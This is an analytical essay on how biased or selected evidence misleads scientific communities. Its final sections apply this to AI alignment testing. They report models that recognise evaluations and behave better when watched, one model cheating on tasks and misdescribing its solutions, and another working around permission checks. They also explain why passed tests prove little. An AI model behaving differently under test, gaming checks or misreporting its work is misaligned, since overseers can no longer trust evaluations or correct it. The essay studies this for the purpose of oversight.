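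The argument assumes that doctors never give patients a drug they think is worse just to learn about it. Holman and Bruner consider this assumption plausible where doctors would find such a test unethical. If independent researchers kept testing the company's drug on more than twice as many patients as the company did, every doctor could stay with the better drug. But the researchers would have to continue indefinitely, and each may leave the work to the others. *Agent-Based Modeling in the Philosophy of Science* describes simulations by Kummerfeld and Zollman (2016) in which scientists could occasionally test the option they thought worse. When each scientist did only as much of this testing as suited her, the community did too little. The same shortage of independent testing can occur in alignment research when outsiders reject a training method and leave its developer as the only one still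 testing it.

### Learning whom to trust

The doctors are easy to mislead because they give the company's results the same weight as everyone else's. Holman and Bruner's remedy is to let each doctor learn how much weight each source deserves.

Each doctor has one bin of balls for every doctor, including herself, and one for the company. Each bin starts with a random number of balls from 0 to 100. She weights each source by its share of all her balls, so if the company's bin holds a tenth of them, its report on 100 patients counts as a report on 10.

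She then compares each report with what she already believes, using a standard statistical test called a t-test. The t-score measures how far the reported success rate is from her own estimate, relative to the variation she would expect by chance in a sample of that size. She changes the number of balls in the source's bin by the rule

new balls = old balls + Λ(1.96 − |t|)

where Λ is a positive constant. By the usual convention, a score beyond 1.96 in either direction is too surprising to put down to chance. The source gains balls if its score is smaller than this and loses them if it is larger. The doctor's initial trust washes out over time, so two sources that keep giving her the same evidence end up with equal weight.

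The table shows the typical t-score of the company's reports for a doctor who correctly believes that its drug works half the time. The scores are calculated from the rule and do not appear in the paper.

| Patients per report | b = .03 | b = .08 | b = .15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.4 | 1.1 | 2.2 |
| 100 | 0.6 | 1.6 | 3.1 |
| 250 | 0.9 | 2.6 | 5.0 |
| 500 | 1.3 | 3.6 | 7.0 |

Doctors can detect a large bias even in small trials, but they usually miss a bias of .03 even with 500 patients. An honest colleague's results also vary by chance and score about 0.8 on average, so a company with a small bias hardly stands out. With a bias of .03 and 100 patients per report, a doctor who kept her correct belief would eventually give the company almost nine-tenths of the weight she gives an honest colleague.

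The simulations show the same pattern. With b = .08 and success rates of .51 and .50, doctors in the fixed network almost never came to prescribe the better drug, but those who could adjust their trust prescribed it 80 percent of the time. Often every doctor ended up ignoring the company and trusting the other doctors about equally. Doctors prescribed the better drug most often when trials were large and, more surprisingly, when the company was very biased. They stop trusting a company that exaggerates too much, so the company does better to keep its bias small. Weatherall and colleagues note that large trials help here by making the biased source easier to recognise, whereas in their own model they help by making spurious results rarer.

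Some doctors go on trusting the company because it has already influenced what they believe. Suppose a doctor believes that the company's drug works 56 percent of the time, and each report she receives covers 500 patients. The company's figure of 58 percent is close to her belief, with a t-score of about 0.9, so she trusts the company more. An honest colleague's figure of 50 percent is further away, with a t-score of about 2.7, so she gives that colleague less weight. The same test would have protected her if her beliefs had been accurate. In some of Holman and Bruner's runs, a minority of doctors kept listening to the company for this reason, although the community almost never settled on the worse drug.

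The rule measures agreement with the doctor's beliefs, which can do harm even when nobody is biased. *Scientific Polarization* (O'Connor and Weatherall 2017) models honest researchers who see all of each other's results but trust them less the further apart their credences are. Without the distrust, every run ended in consensus. When researchers ignored evidence from colleagues whose beliefs were too far from their own, half of the runs ended in a permanent split, 40 percent in agreement on the truth and 10 percent in agreement on the falsehood, though O'Connor and Weatherall warn that these percentages depend on the settings they chose. The split arises because researchers who are already convinced learn quickly from a good result, while sceptics learn little from it, so their beliefs move further apart until the sceptics ignore the others' results. O'Connor and Weatherall see a similar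 division over chronic Lyme disease, where two groups of doctors dismiss each other's studies even though both want to help patients.

The benefit of this kind of trust may also be temporary. *The Temporal Dynamics of Belief-based Updating of Epistemic Trust* (2019) reports simulations of 50 agents in which those who adjusted their trust according to their own beliefs did better at first than those whose trust was fixed. The agents with fixed trust later caught up, and in one setting they clearly overtook the others.

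Agents can avoid this circularity if they find out who was right. Douven and Kriegeskorte (2026), in *The Emergent Basis of Expert Trust*, built simulated agents from 376 people's judgments of how probable 1,200 general-knowledge claims were. Each agent repeatedly compared its answer to a claim with another agent's, learned whether the claim was true, and became more likely to consult whichever of the two had been closer, even if that was itself. Over time, the agents consulted the most accurate members more often. Holman and Bruner's doctors can't learn this way because nobody tells them a drug's true success rate.

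Good records of past accuracy are not always enough either. In Huang's model in *Track Records*, agents estimate how often a coin lands heads and can see how well the others have predicted past tosses. When agents also adopted the opinions of those with the best records, the community became less accurate and worse at recognising its real experts, because it converged too early on the views of a few agents. The agents share their conclusions but not their evidence, so they can't tell how much evidence supports a popular opinion.

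Holman and Bruner think that medicine should give less weight to industry-sponsored studies, even when they are as well designed as others. They cite a review of 56 trials funded by makers of arthritis drugs, all of which found the sponsor's drug at least as good as its competitor. The British agency NICE considered and rejected such a discount. A record of 56 out of 56 is strong evidence that something favours the sponsor, but it doesn't show what. The trials could have a shifted success rate, or companies could run unbiased trials and withhold the unfavourable ones. Discounting by source would weaken the sponsor's influence in either case. The t-test is more limited, because it compares sources only through the doctor's beliefs and would not expose a bias that all testers share.

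### When the evidence keeps coming, or runs out

The contrarians in Lewandowsky and colleagues' climate model were as stubborn as the drug company, but they only delayed agreement among the scientists, even when they made up 20 percent of the community and sent half of the messages. When they made up 3 percent of the community and sent 3 percent of the messages, they caused hardly any delay.

The scientists reach agreement without learning to distrust anybody. They get a new temperature reading every year whatever they believe, whereas a doctor who stops prescribing a drug gets no more results of her own on it. Lewandowsky and colleagues think this independent evidence is probably why the majority kept its view. They contrast their result with theoretical work on how opinions spread, in which a committed minority of 10 percent was enough to convert everyone else.

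The contrarians are also a milder source of error than the company. They tell other scientists the trend they measured before applying their own bias to it, so only their choice of a short period distorts what those scientists hear. Even three-year trends show warming on average, and unbiased agents who looked at nothing else still became convinced, but the company's reports favour the false view on average. The climate model is therefore good evidence that a steady supply of honest data helps, but it doesn't test whether such data help against a source whose data favour the false view.

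In *Industry Influencing Collective Scientific Reasoning* (2025), Schöppl objects to the bandit framework itself. Schöppl argues that bandit models oversimplify both the questions scientists investigate and the arguments they exchange, and that the agents make strategic choices that are hard to justify outside particular fields such as drug trials. Doctors have to choose a treatment for each patient, but a scientist who doubts a theory can often study it without acting on it.

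Schöppl's agents exchange facts about a single case. In one example, they are trying to work out whether a patient has lung cancer, and the facts include whether the patient smokes, has an abnormal X-ray or is short of breath. Each fact is either true or false and doesn't change. The agents know exactly how the facts bear on the question, never doubt a true report and update by Bayes' rule. A patient with cancer may not be short of breath, and an agent who hears only this true fact will think cancer less likely.

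The main simulations had 30 agents with an average of two links each and nine possible pieces of evidence, three of them uninformative when taken alone. Schöppl measured the agents' average distance from the belief that all the evidence together would support. In an honest community, this error started at about a third and had almost disappeared after 60 to 70 steps. Schöppl then made a quarter of the agents misleading, so that they shared only the true facts that pointed the wrong way. Between steps 10 and 50, the error was roughly double that in the honest community, and some error remained after 100 steps. In about a fifth of the runs, the misleading agents had no misleading facts to share, so the effect was larger in the rest.

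The average includes the misleading agents' own beliefs, which accounts for some of the increase. It can't account for all of it, because in one run Schöppl describes, two misleading facts spread so fast that they initially led the whole population astray. A milder strategy, in which a quarter of the agents investigated and shared the least informative facts first, also increased the error by crowding out better arguments.

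These agents select from real evidence, as in selective sharing, but they can't keep producing more of it. Once everyone has heard the misleading facts, repeating them has no further effect, and the honest agents gradually find the remaining facts. The misleading agents help in the long run, since the facts they spread are part of the full record. Schöppl regards the model as a best case for science, because real companies can fund new studies and real scientists are not perfect reasoners.

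In all three models, a biased minority can hold back a community whose other members are honest and reason well. The damage is permanent in Holman and Bruner's fixed network, because the company can keep producing biased results forever while honest tests of its drug stop whenever the doctors give it up. If honest evidence keeps arriving, as in the climate model, or the misleading evidence runs out, as in Schöppl's, the community mostly recovers. But a temporary error can still harm anyone who has to act before it ends. Schöppl points out that outsiders who asked the scientists at the wrong moment would get an answer that served the industry, and an AI developer or regulator may have to decide on a release at such a moment.

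## Whether a careful reader can correct for selected evidence

A sensible person would not treat a propagandist's studies as a fair sample, so the policy makers' credulity may be as much to blame for their error as the propagandist. Weatherall and colleagues partly accept this objection. They say policy makers might adjust how they update when some of their evidence has been filtered, an idea they credit to David Manheim, but they leave the question of when this would work to future research.

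To apply Bayes' rule, a reader has to compare how probable it was that she would receive exactly this evidence if B were better with how probable it was if B were worse. Both probabilities depend on how the results reached her as well as on how the scientists obtained them, so she need not take the results at face value. The policy makers are misled because they don't account for how the results reached them.

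### Counting the missing studies

Suppose B succeeds either 55 or 45 percent of the time, and a reader starts with even odds. Scientists run twenty studies of ten draws each. A propagandist shares every study with fewer than five successes and no others. Five studies qualify, with 3, 3, 3, 4 and 4 successes. These figures come from the odds formula, not from a published paper.

A naive reader sees 16 more failures than successes. Her odds on B fall by a factor of (.55/.45)^16, which leaves her about 25 to 1 against B.

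A careful reader knows that the scientists ran twenty studies and knows the propagandist's rule, so she can infer that each of the fifteen missing studies had at least five successes. A study has at least five successes 74 percent of the time if B is better but only 50 percent if B is worse. Each missing study therefore multiplies her odds on B by 1.49, about as much as reading a study with six successes would. Together the fifteen missing studies multiply her odds by about 396 and the five she has read divide them by 25, so she ends with odds of about 16 to 1 in favour of B.

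Her conclusion also makes sense without the arithmetic. If B were worse, about ten of the twenty studies would have had fewer than five successes, and the propagandist would have shared all of them. He shared only five, which is what she would expect if B is better.

The same five studies support very different conclusions depending on how many the scientists ran in total. If they had run ten, the careful reader would end at 3.4 to 1 against B. With thirteen she would be back at about even odds, and with thirty she would be at about 860 to 1 in favour. The naive reader reasons as if the scientists had run only five.

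What the reader can infer also depends on the rule the propagandist uses to select studies. If the propagandist always shared the five worst of twenty studies, however good or bad they were, the reader would learn nothing from how many she received. She would still learn something from how mild the worst results were, but she would end only about 2.3 to 1 in favour of B.

### When nobody knows how many studies there were

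Readers of scientific journals rarely know how many studies went unpublished. Heesen and Bright (2025), in *Publication bias is bad for science if not necessarily scientists*, ask what a scientist can still learn without knowing this. In their main example, researchers estimate the size of an effect, and each study's estimate varies by chance around the true value. Journals publish an estimate only if it is far enough from zero to be statistically significant.

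A scientist who ignores this filter will overestimate the effect. For example, if the true effect is as large as the typical chance error in one study, about 17 percent of studies reach the usual threshold for significance, and their estimates average 2.45 times the true effect. As more studies appear, the scientist becomes more certain of the inflated figure.

Heesen and Bright's well-informed scientist corrects for the filter. For each possible size of the effect, she calculates

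corrected probability of a result = probability of the result / probability that a study is published

Small effects rarely produce publishable results, so the division makes them more plausible relative to large ones. With enough published studies, her estimate converges on the truth. She doesn't need to know the journals' practices in advance. If she starts with an open mind about them, she can learn how strong the filter is from the pattern of published results, because filtering changes that pattern. But if she has ruled out the kind of filtering that is actually happening, she generally cannot learn about it this way.

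The same correction works in the twenty-study example for a reader who knows the propagandist's rule but not the number of studies. She asks how probable each result is among the studies he would share. If B is better, 29 percent of those studies have three successes and 61 percent have four. If B is worse, the figures are 33 and 47 percent. A study with three successes is now only slight evidence against B, and one with four is slight evidence for it. She learns almost nothing from all five studies, which leave her odds at 1.08 to 1 in favour of B.

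She avoids the naive reader's error and will eventually find the truth, but she takes much longer than someone who knows the total. The table compares four readers who start at even odds, in a case where B is better. The last column gives the number of studies the scientists must run, if results are average, before each reader is 99 percent sure that B is better.

| What the reader has | Odds after the twenty studies | Studies needed for 99 percent |
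|---|---|---|
| All the results | About 60 to 1 for B, if the fifteen missing results are average | 23 |
| The shared results, the rule and the total | 16 to 1 for B | 34 |
| The shared results and the rule | 1.08 to 1 for B | About 360 |
| The shared results only, taken at face value | 25 to 1 against B | Never |

A reader who knows how many studies the scientists ran can correct for most of what the propagandist hides, and even a rough idea of the total helps. For example, a reader who knows the rule and thinks the scientists were equally likely to have run five studies or twenty ends up at about 4.7 to 1 in favour of B. This is because five unfavourable results out of five would be very unlikely if B is better and quite unusual even if it is worse.

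When a propagandist selects from other people's published work, a reader can in principle search the literature and count how many studies there are. But if a company runs its own studies and withholds most of them, only the company knows how many it ran. Biased production may therefore be harder to correct for than selective sharing, although selective sharing often works better on the credulous policy makers in the model. A regulator who reads an AI developer's favourable test results has the same difficulty if the developer doesn't disclose how many tests it ran.

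### When silence gives bad news away

So far the propagandist has followed a fixed rule, but he might change it if he knew that his readers were suspicious. Milgrom (1981) studies a market version of this situation in *Good News and Bad News*, where a salesman can withhold information about his product and buyers expect whatever he withholds to be unfavourable.

Suppose a product's quality is a whole number from 1 to 10, each equally likely, and the seller can prove it at no cost. If all sellers kept quiet, buyers would assume the average, 5.5, so a seller with a quality of 6 or more would gain by revealing it. Buyers would then take silence to mean a quality between 1 and 5, with an average of 3, so sellers with a 4 or a 5 would reveal theirs too. This process, which economists call unravelling, continues until only the seller with the worst product has no reason to reveal its quality, and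 buyers can infer that quality from his silence.

A reader this suspicious would assume that every study the propagandist withheld strongly favoured B. The propagandist would then do better to release the studies with five successes, then those with six, and so on, until he was withholding almost none. If this unravelling worked perfectly, neither selective sharing nor biased production would mislead anyone.

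The argument requires the reader to know that the sender has the information and which conclusion he favours. The sender must be able to prove what he reveals and unable to fake it, and revealing it must be little burden to him. He must also expect her to draw the right inference from his silence.

The first condition is the hardest to meet in science. If readers don't know whether a company ran a further study, its silence could mean that the study went badly or that it never took place, so they can't assume the worst about every study it might have run. A company with bad results can then pass for one that has no results. The other conditions fail too. Writing up a study takes time, so a researcher may leave a dull result unpublished without wanting to hide it. Propagandists can also hide which conclusion they favour by posing as a neutral committee, as the tobacco companies did.

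Preregistration partly meets the first condition. Before carrying out a study, researchers who preregister it describe its hypotheses, methods and planned analyses in a way that others can verify, so others can see that the study was planned even if its results never appear. In the twenty-study example, a complete register would raise the odds for a reader who knows the rule from 1.08 to 1 to 16 to 1, even if the propagandist released no further results.

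### Readers who rely on go-betweens

Some critics of preregistration argue that scientists would gain more from better theories, which would help them reason sensibly about a biased literature. Heesen and Bright make assumptions as favourable to this argument as they can, and show that under these assumptions an ideal scientist might sometimes even prefer publication bias.

Their proof assumes that reading each study takes a scientist a little time. Suppose she needs to know only whether an effect is positive or negative. A very large estimate almost settles the question by itself. If journals publish only sufficiently extreme results, the one study she sees leaves so little doubt that reading the others is not worth her time. However little time reading takes, some threshold for publication is high enough to make this true.

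Heesen and Bright regard this case as contrived. Scientists more often want to know how large an effect is, and an extreme result is not especially informative about that. Heesen and Bright simulated this more typical problem with four combinations of settings, varying how much effort reading took. In two of the four, readers did better when journals published everything, at every level of effort tried. In the other two, publication bias became preferable once reading took enough effort. Naive readers always did worse than well-informed ones under publication bias, so seeing everything was worth more reading effort to them.

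Naive readers matter because society gets most of the benefit of science through them. These readers, whom Heesen and Bright call go-betweens, are the journalists, civil servants, consultants and lobbyists who pass on scientific results or turn them into policy. Few of them do research, so they don't know from experience which studies go unpublished. Even if every scientist could correct perfectly for publication bias, the public would still act on what the go-betweens had understood. Heesen and Bright conclude that it can be right to burden scientists with a policy such as mandatory preregistration even when they would gain little from it themselves.

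This is a good reply to the objection that the policy makers in the propaganda model are too credulous. They are credulous, but they represent people who have little time for science and no inside knowledge of it. Heesen and Bright argue that real go-betweens are poorly informed, but they don't measure how credulous those go-betweens are, which is an empirical question.

As a remedy for publication bias, a register that lists studies without their results helps only careful readers. A naive reader ignores the missing studies and remains 25 to 1 against B. Go-betweens need the missing results, or a summary by someone who has taken them into account. Heesen and Bright add that any policy against publication bias could have side effects. For instance, if journals agreed to publish studies before seeing the results, established scientists might get these agreements more easily, which would put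 their junior colleagues at a disadvantage. They also mention the alternative of changing the go-betweens' norms and incentives.

### When readers guess whom to distrust

A reader who knows neither the total number of studies nor the rule used to select them may give less weight to sources she suspects. This offers limited protection, because discounting can weaken misleading evidence but can't show her that the missing studies support the opposite conclusion. If the naive reader counted each of the propagandist's five studies at half its weight, she would still end up with odds of about 5 to 1 against B.

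A careful reader also shouldn't treat the propagandist's reports as evidence for the opposite view. With five unfavourable studies out of twenty, doing so would lead her to the right conclusion only by luck. If he had shared ten unfavourable studies, with each result appearing twice as often, she would end with odds of about 11 to 1 against B, while someone who reversed every report would end with odds of more than 600 to 1 in favour.

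Discounting works better against false reports. Ball, Koliousis and colleagues (2024), in *Misinformation and higher-order evidence*, simulated communities of 64 agents who knew what share of their colleagues reported accurately, but not which ones. The unreliable agents either reported random results or reversed their real ones, so that each success became a failure. "Gullible" agents ignored the warning and believed every report. "Aligned" agents used Jeffrey's rule, a version of Bayes' rule for uncertain evidence:

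new credence = r × (credence if the report is true) + (1 − r) × (credence if the report is false)

Here r is the agent's confidence in the report, which aligned agents set equal to the share of reliable colleagues. Ball and colleagues ran each combination of settings 500 times. The table shows the percentage of consensuses that favored the better option when the unreliable agents reversed their results. With no unreliable agents, the figure was 97.8 percent.

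| Share of reliable agents | Gullible | Aligned |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 87.2% | 97.6% |
| 50% | 39.8% | 98.4% |
| 25% | 1.8% | 93.8% |

Ball and colleagues conclude that caution makes a community more accurate but usually slower. Their figures support the gain in accuracy better than the loss of speed. When a quarter of agents were reliable and the rest reported at random, aligned agents took a median of 1,315 rounds to reach the truth, while gullible agents took 847. But when unreliable agents reversed their results and at least half the community was reliable, aligned agents were both faster and more accurate.

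These agents have an advantage that real readers usually lack, because somebody has told them exactly how common unreliable reports are. Real readers have to guess, and many judge a source by whether they agree with it. Holman and Bruner's doctors, for instance, trusted sources whose reports fitted their own estimates. The researchers in O'Connor and Weatherall's model of polarisation also use Jeffrey's rule, but they set r by a different formula:

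r = 1 − min(1, d × m) × (1 − p)

Here d is the distance between the two credences, m measures how quickly distrust grows, and p is how probable the researcher thought the result was before hearing of it. Once d × m reaches 1, r equals p, so the report doesn't change her credence. With m = 2, she ignores everyone whose credence differs from hers by .5 or more.

O'Connor and Weatherall give an example of how a small disagreement grows. One researcher has a credence of .6 in B and another has .3. The first tests B, gets a good result and raises her credence to .88, while the second partly discounts the result and raises hers only to .45. Both have moved towards the truth, but the gap between their credences has grown from .3 to .43, so the sceptic will give the next good result even less weight.

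With m = 1, researchers never ignore each other completely, and the community always reaches a consensus eventually, though this takes two or three times as long on average as without distrust. Greater distrust leaves more researchers with the false belief. O'Connor and Weatherall also tried a version in which researchers treat a report from someone they strongly distrust as evidence for the opposite view. Lasting splits became slightly more common, and more researchers usually ended up wrong. *Endogenous Epistemic Factionalization* extends the model to researchers with several beliefs. Disagreement on one question can then reduce trust on another, so the community divides into factions that disagree about many things at once.

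Everyone in this model is honest, so distrust can only do harm, but a community with a propagandist needs some way to discount his reports. O'Connor and Weatherall propose that scientists could learn to doubt sources whose results persistently differ from those of most other sources. Like the careful reader, these scientists would judge a source by the pattern of its reports and not by whether they like its conclusions. O'Connor and Weatherall think this might avoid polarisation, but they didn't test it. The method would fail if most sources shared the same bias.

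### What people do with selective truths

*A Computational Account of Epistemic Vigilance* (Fang, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) models listeners who hear only true statements from speakers who may have an agenda. For example, an investigator with pharmaceutical funding truthfully reports that some patients improved but omits that most did not. Credulous listeners assume that the speaker wants to inform them, so they learn quickly from helpful speakers but are easily misled by persuasive ones. Vigilant listeners consider what else the speaker could have said. The investigator would have said "most" if most patients had improved, so "some" suggests that most did not. Vigilant listeners recover the truth more accurately, even from speakers who care only about persuasion, but they learn more slowly. This is a simulation of how listeners could reason, and does not show that people do.

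Experiments with people give some reason for optimism. *Rational Vigilance of Motivated Communication* (2025) reports two preregistered online experiments in which 626 and 555 US participants judged advice about financial, property and medical decisions. Participants discounted the advice when a selfish speaker stood to gain from manipulating them, and discounted it less when the speaker seemed benevolent. When speaker and listener shared the payoff, incentives made participants trust the speaker more. Their judgments closely followed a model of rational vigilance and did not fit simpler rules of thumb.

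People seem to find selected evidence harder to handle than self-interested advice. In one experiment, participants guessed the size and position of a hidden rectangle from true clues. They usually noticed when a source was unhelpful, but had trouble recognising and correcting for clues chosen to mislead them. Knowing a speaker's motive may be enough to make people cautious about advice. But a reader who sees five unfavourable studies of B, and knows the sender wants her to reject it, still can't tell whether to accept or reject B until she has some idea of how many studies he left out.

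## Alignment failures that tests do not reveal

A developer judging an AI training method may have every test result, all from honest testers, and still reach the wrong conclusion, because the tests themselves can be biased in the method's favour. This differs from the problem of a propagandist who selects which studies to share, because that selection can't mislead a reader who can see all the studies.

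The bandit model can describe this situation with few changes. Option A is an established training method with a known record, and option B is a new one. A draw is one run of an alignment evaluation on a model trained with the method, and it counts as a success, or pass, if the trained model behaves as intended. The success rate that matters is how often the trained model behaves as intended in real use. This application and the calculations below do not come from a published paper. The experiments are published, but they were not designed to test a network model.

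The match is imperfect because testers usually look for situations that invite misbehaviour, so a model may fail more often in tests than in use. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 (2026), the safety report that accompanied these two versions of one model, warns that many absolute scores in its main behavioural audit are hard to interpret and are useful mainly for comparing models. A developer choosing between two methods can still use tests that are too hard, as long as they are equally hard on both. But a test that favours one method more than real use would could lead the developer to choose the wrong one.

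### An error that every tester shares

Suppose method A works half the time and method B, from the earlier example, works 45 percent of the time in real use but 55 percent in tests. A laboratory working alone that runs one ten-draw study per round needs about 23 rounds to become 99 percent sure that B is better. Ten laboratories that share all their results need only three. With more testers and better communication, the community reaches the false belief sooner.

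The same thing happens at more realistic failure rates. Suppose a reader is deciding whether a method's models misbehave 1 percent or 3 percent of the time, and the models misbehave 3 percent of the time in use but 1 percent of the time in tests. Each passed test multiplies the reader's odds on the lower rate by .99/.97, or about 1.02, and each failed test divides them by 3. If 1 percent of the tests fail, about 500 tests take the reader from even odds to 99 percent confidence in the wrong rate.

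In the tobacco case, somebody was hiding results, so a suspicious reader could ask how many studies were missing. Here nobody is hiding results, and a complete register of tests would only add more results with a success rate of 55 percent.

Comparing sources doesn't help either. In Holman and Bruner's model, doctors could learn to distrust the drug company because its results differed from their colleagues'. But if every laboratory's tests have the same bias, their results agree. If an outside group built more realistic tests and reported the true 45 percent, its results would differ from the laboratories', and researchers who adjusted their trust as the doctors did would trust it less.

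People who use the model can supply the accurate results that the tests lack. The formula used for the drug company implies that the community in this example needs one accurate result from real use for every test result to stay undecided between A and B. People use AI models far more often than they test them, but a conversation counts as a result only if somebody checks whether the model behaved as intended. Developers automate some of this checking. Anthropic monitored Mythos 5.1 in use inside the company and found it working around restrictions such as permission checks in fewer than 0.01 percent of the monitored responses. This evidence comes from real work rather than invented scenarios, but it includes only misbehaviour that the monitor can detect, so a kind of failure that both the tests and the monitor miss would remain hidden.

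### How much a run of passes can prove

The examples so far assume a reader who takes the tests at face value. A more careful reader allows for the possibility that the tests are misleading. The odds formula shows how much she can still learn from them.

Suppose a model is either good, meaning that it always behaves as intended, or bad, meaning that it misbehaves in some situations that matter. A bad model might recognise a whole family of tests and behave well in all of them. Call the probability of this *a*. If a bad model does not recognise the tests, it passes each one with probability q. A good model is certain to pass n tests in a row. For a bad model, the probability is

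a + (1 − a) × q^n

The likelihood ratio in favour of "good" is 1 divided by this number. As the passes accumulate, q^n shrinks towards zero but the first term stays fixed, so the ratio can never exceed 1/*a*. If *a* is .5, no number of passes can favour "good" over "bad" by more than 2 to 1, and a reader who starts at even odds can be at most 67 percent sure that the model is good.

The table shows the likelihood ratio, assuming a bad model that does not recognise the tests would pass each one 90 percent of the time.

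| Passes in a row | *a* = 0 | *a* = .01 | *a* = .1 | *a* = .5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.9 | 2.8 | 2.4 | 1.5 |
| 20 | 8.2 | 7.7 | 4.8 | 1.8 |
| 50 | 194 | 66 | 9.6 | 2.0 |
| 100 | About 38,000 | Almost 100 | 10 | 2.0 |
| Limit | None | 100 | 10 | 2 |

The first passes are useful evidence even when *a* is large, because they rule out bad models that don't recognise the tests, but later passes add almost nothing. A reader who starts at even odds can become 99 percent sure that the model is good only if *a* is about 1 percent or less, and she can't learn the value of *a* from the passes.

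Testing also changes which bad methods remain. Suppose a developer tries 100 methods, of which 20 are good and 80 are bad, and eight of the bad ones produce models that recognise the tests. Thorough testing eliminates the other 72 bad methods. Eight of the remaining 28 methods are bad, and more testing of the same kind will not remove them.

The limit depends on the model recognising all the tests or none of them. If a bad model had an even chance of recognising each test independently, it would pass each test with probability .95, and 100 passes would favour "good" by about 169 to 1. The limit arises because one cause can produce all the passes. That cause could be recognition, or it could be training on scenarios that resemble the tests, as it may have been for Claude Sonnet 4.5. With such training, *a* is the probability that a bad method has removed the failures from the whole test family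 and left them elsewhere.

If a good model never misbehaves, one genuine failure shows that a model is not good. Tests with a shared bias can therefore still find problems, even though passing them is poor evidence that there are none.

### Models that recognise tests

How much this limit matters in practice depends on whether models recognise tests and whether they behave better when they do. Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell that it is being tested. Researchers often measure it by reading the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers. In *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk about the work of the safety organisation Apollo Research, Hobbhahn (2025) says that Apollo's tests first showed unprompted awareness with Claude Sonnet 3.7, which raised the possibility of a test in about 1 or 2 percent of cases.

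Later models mentioned much more often that their alignment might be under test. *Metagaming Matters for Training, Evaluation, and Oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026), published by OpenAI, traces this increase through part of the training of the company's o3 model. That part used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, to improve the model's abilities. It came before any safety training and included no alignment scenarios. Even so, the share of alignment evaluations in which the model mentioned that its alignment might be under test rose from 2 percent to 20.6 percent. The share stayed at zero on tests of ability, so the model was not simply calling everything an alignment test.

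Schoen and Nitishinskaya also measured metagaming, their term for any reasoning about rewards or oversight that lie outside the scenario's story. Metagaming increased on both alignment tests and capability tests. Longer reasoning does not explain the increase, because in one scenario metagaming became steadily more common while the reasoning stayed about the same length.

Alignment training can also increase evaluation awareness. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research published a study of training meant to stop models from scheming, or covertly pursuing their own aims. According to Hobbhahn, some of this training at least doubled evaluation awareness. At one stage the researchers removed every training example in which the model showed awareness of being evaluated, but awareness still rose. If covert behaviour falls after such training, the model may have become more honest or just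 better at recognising tests.

Newer models show no sign of a reversal. For Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, Anthropic looked for awareness of being tested in the model's internal activity as well as in what it wrote. An AI investigator with tools for interpreting that activity reviewed each audit transcript, and an AI judge scored it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the model internally treated the situation as a test and this shaped a real choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43 percent of Mythos 5.2's transcripts scored 6 or more, compared with 36 percent for Claude Opus 5.5, 35 percent for Mythos 5.1 and 32 percent for Opus 5.

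If these scores are accurate, they weaken the argument that biased tests can still compare models. A bias cancels out in a comparison if it is the same for every model. But if awareness improves behaviour in tests and is more common in newer models, it could account for part of the apparent improvement from one model to the next. cheema complains that Anthropic's report gives little or no estimate of how much, or in which direction, awareness changes Mythos 5.2's behaviour. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) does acknowledge, as a limitation, that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes.

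### What happens when awareness is added or removed

A model could detect that it is being tested and still behave as it otherwise would. To find out whether this awareness changes its behaviour, researchers have to vary the awareness while keeping the situation the same.

OpenAI and Apollo Research edited the model's written reasoning about being evaluated. Covert behaviour increased when they removed this reasoning from cases that contained it, and decreased when they inserted such reasoning from another transcript into cases that lacked it. Hobbhahn describes the change as statistically clear but incomplete, and suggests it may be incomplete because the model weighs many considerations besides the test, or because deleting the visible words leaves some of the awareness in place.

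Anthropic's researchers instead intervened inside the model. They identified internal features that had become more active while Claude Sonnet 4.5 was learning to behave well. Many related to evaluation or fakeness, including fictional or suspicious content. The researchers then suppressed some of these features. According to Hobbhahn, suppressing the feature for fake or suspicious content made the model mention tests much less often and misbehave more. One would expect this if the model had behaved well partly because the scenarios looked fake. Hobbhahn adds that some questions about cause and effect remain. A feature for suspicious content may have other uses, such as helping the model notice fraud, and losing them could make its behaviour worse.

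Anthropic repeated this kind of experiment on a later model with a milder result. *Evaluation Awareness*, an online summary of Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Mythos Preview (2026), reports internal awareness in about 29 percent of cases. Suppressing it made the model more willing to cooperate with misuse but had limited effect on deception or power-seeking, and the model still misbehaved less than its predecessors. Awareness therefore explains some of the good test results but apparently not most of the improvement. This conclusion depends on how well the suppression worked, and it may have missed some of the awareness.

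A much simpler experiment is to tell the model that it is in a test. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) used a task with an obvious opportunity to cheat and added one line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34 percent of runs without the line and 7 percent with it. For Fable 5.1, the figures were 57 and 53 percent. peralice calls the work very tentative, since it took only a couple of days and tested one line in one environment.

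The difference for Fable 5.2 is large enough to change what a small evaluation would find. At a cheating rate of 34 percent, the chance of seeing no cheating in 20 runs is about 1 in 4,000. At 7 percent, it is almost 1 in 4. If a scenario is as obviously a test as the one with the added line, a tester could easily see no cheating in 20 runs from a model that cheats in a third of its runs when nobody mentions a test.

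peralice also ran Fable 5.2 on an unfinished benchmark of similar opportunities to cheat. The model hardly ever cheated in most of the environments, and its average of about 10 percent was a third of the next best model's. But on an ordinary programming task with flaws in its scoring, where nothing had been planted to tempt the model, it did cheat. It also sometimes misdescribed its solutions, so that peralice at first took correct verdicts of cheating for errors by the grader. peralice's impression is that in these other respects Fable 5.2 is about as dishonest as Opus 5.5, and that the big improvement is confined to recognisable tests of cheating.

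### When awareness makes little difference

Other experiments have found that a model's behaviour changes very little when it says it is being tested. One set covered eight open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, and used questions about safety, alignment, moral dilemmas and politics. A remark about being tested had almost no effect on a model's answers when it was inserted a third of the way through the reasoning. Removing such remarks had only small effects, and answers to the alignment questions barely changed in any version of the experiment. A remark inserted at the very start had more influence, mainly by making political answers less committal. Models may often settle on an answer early and mention the test afterwards.

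These results are good evidence that a model's mention of being tested does not always spoil the result, but weaker evidence that the tests are sound. The models already behaved well on most of the safety and alignment questions, so knowing about the test could not have improved their behaviour much. A model may also still recognise the test after a remark about it is removed from its written reasoning, and many models did mention the test again after the researchers cut such remarks.

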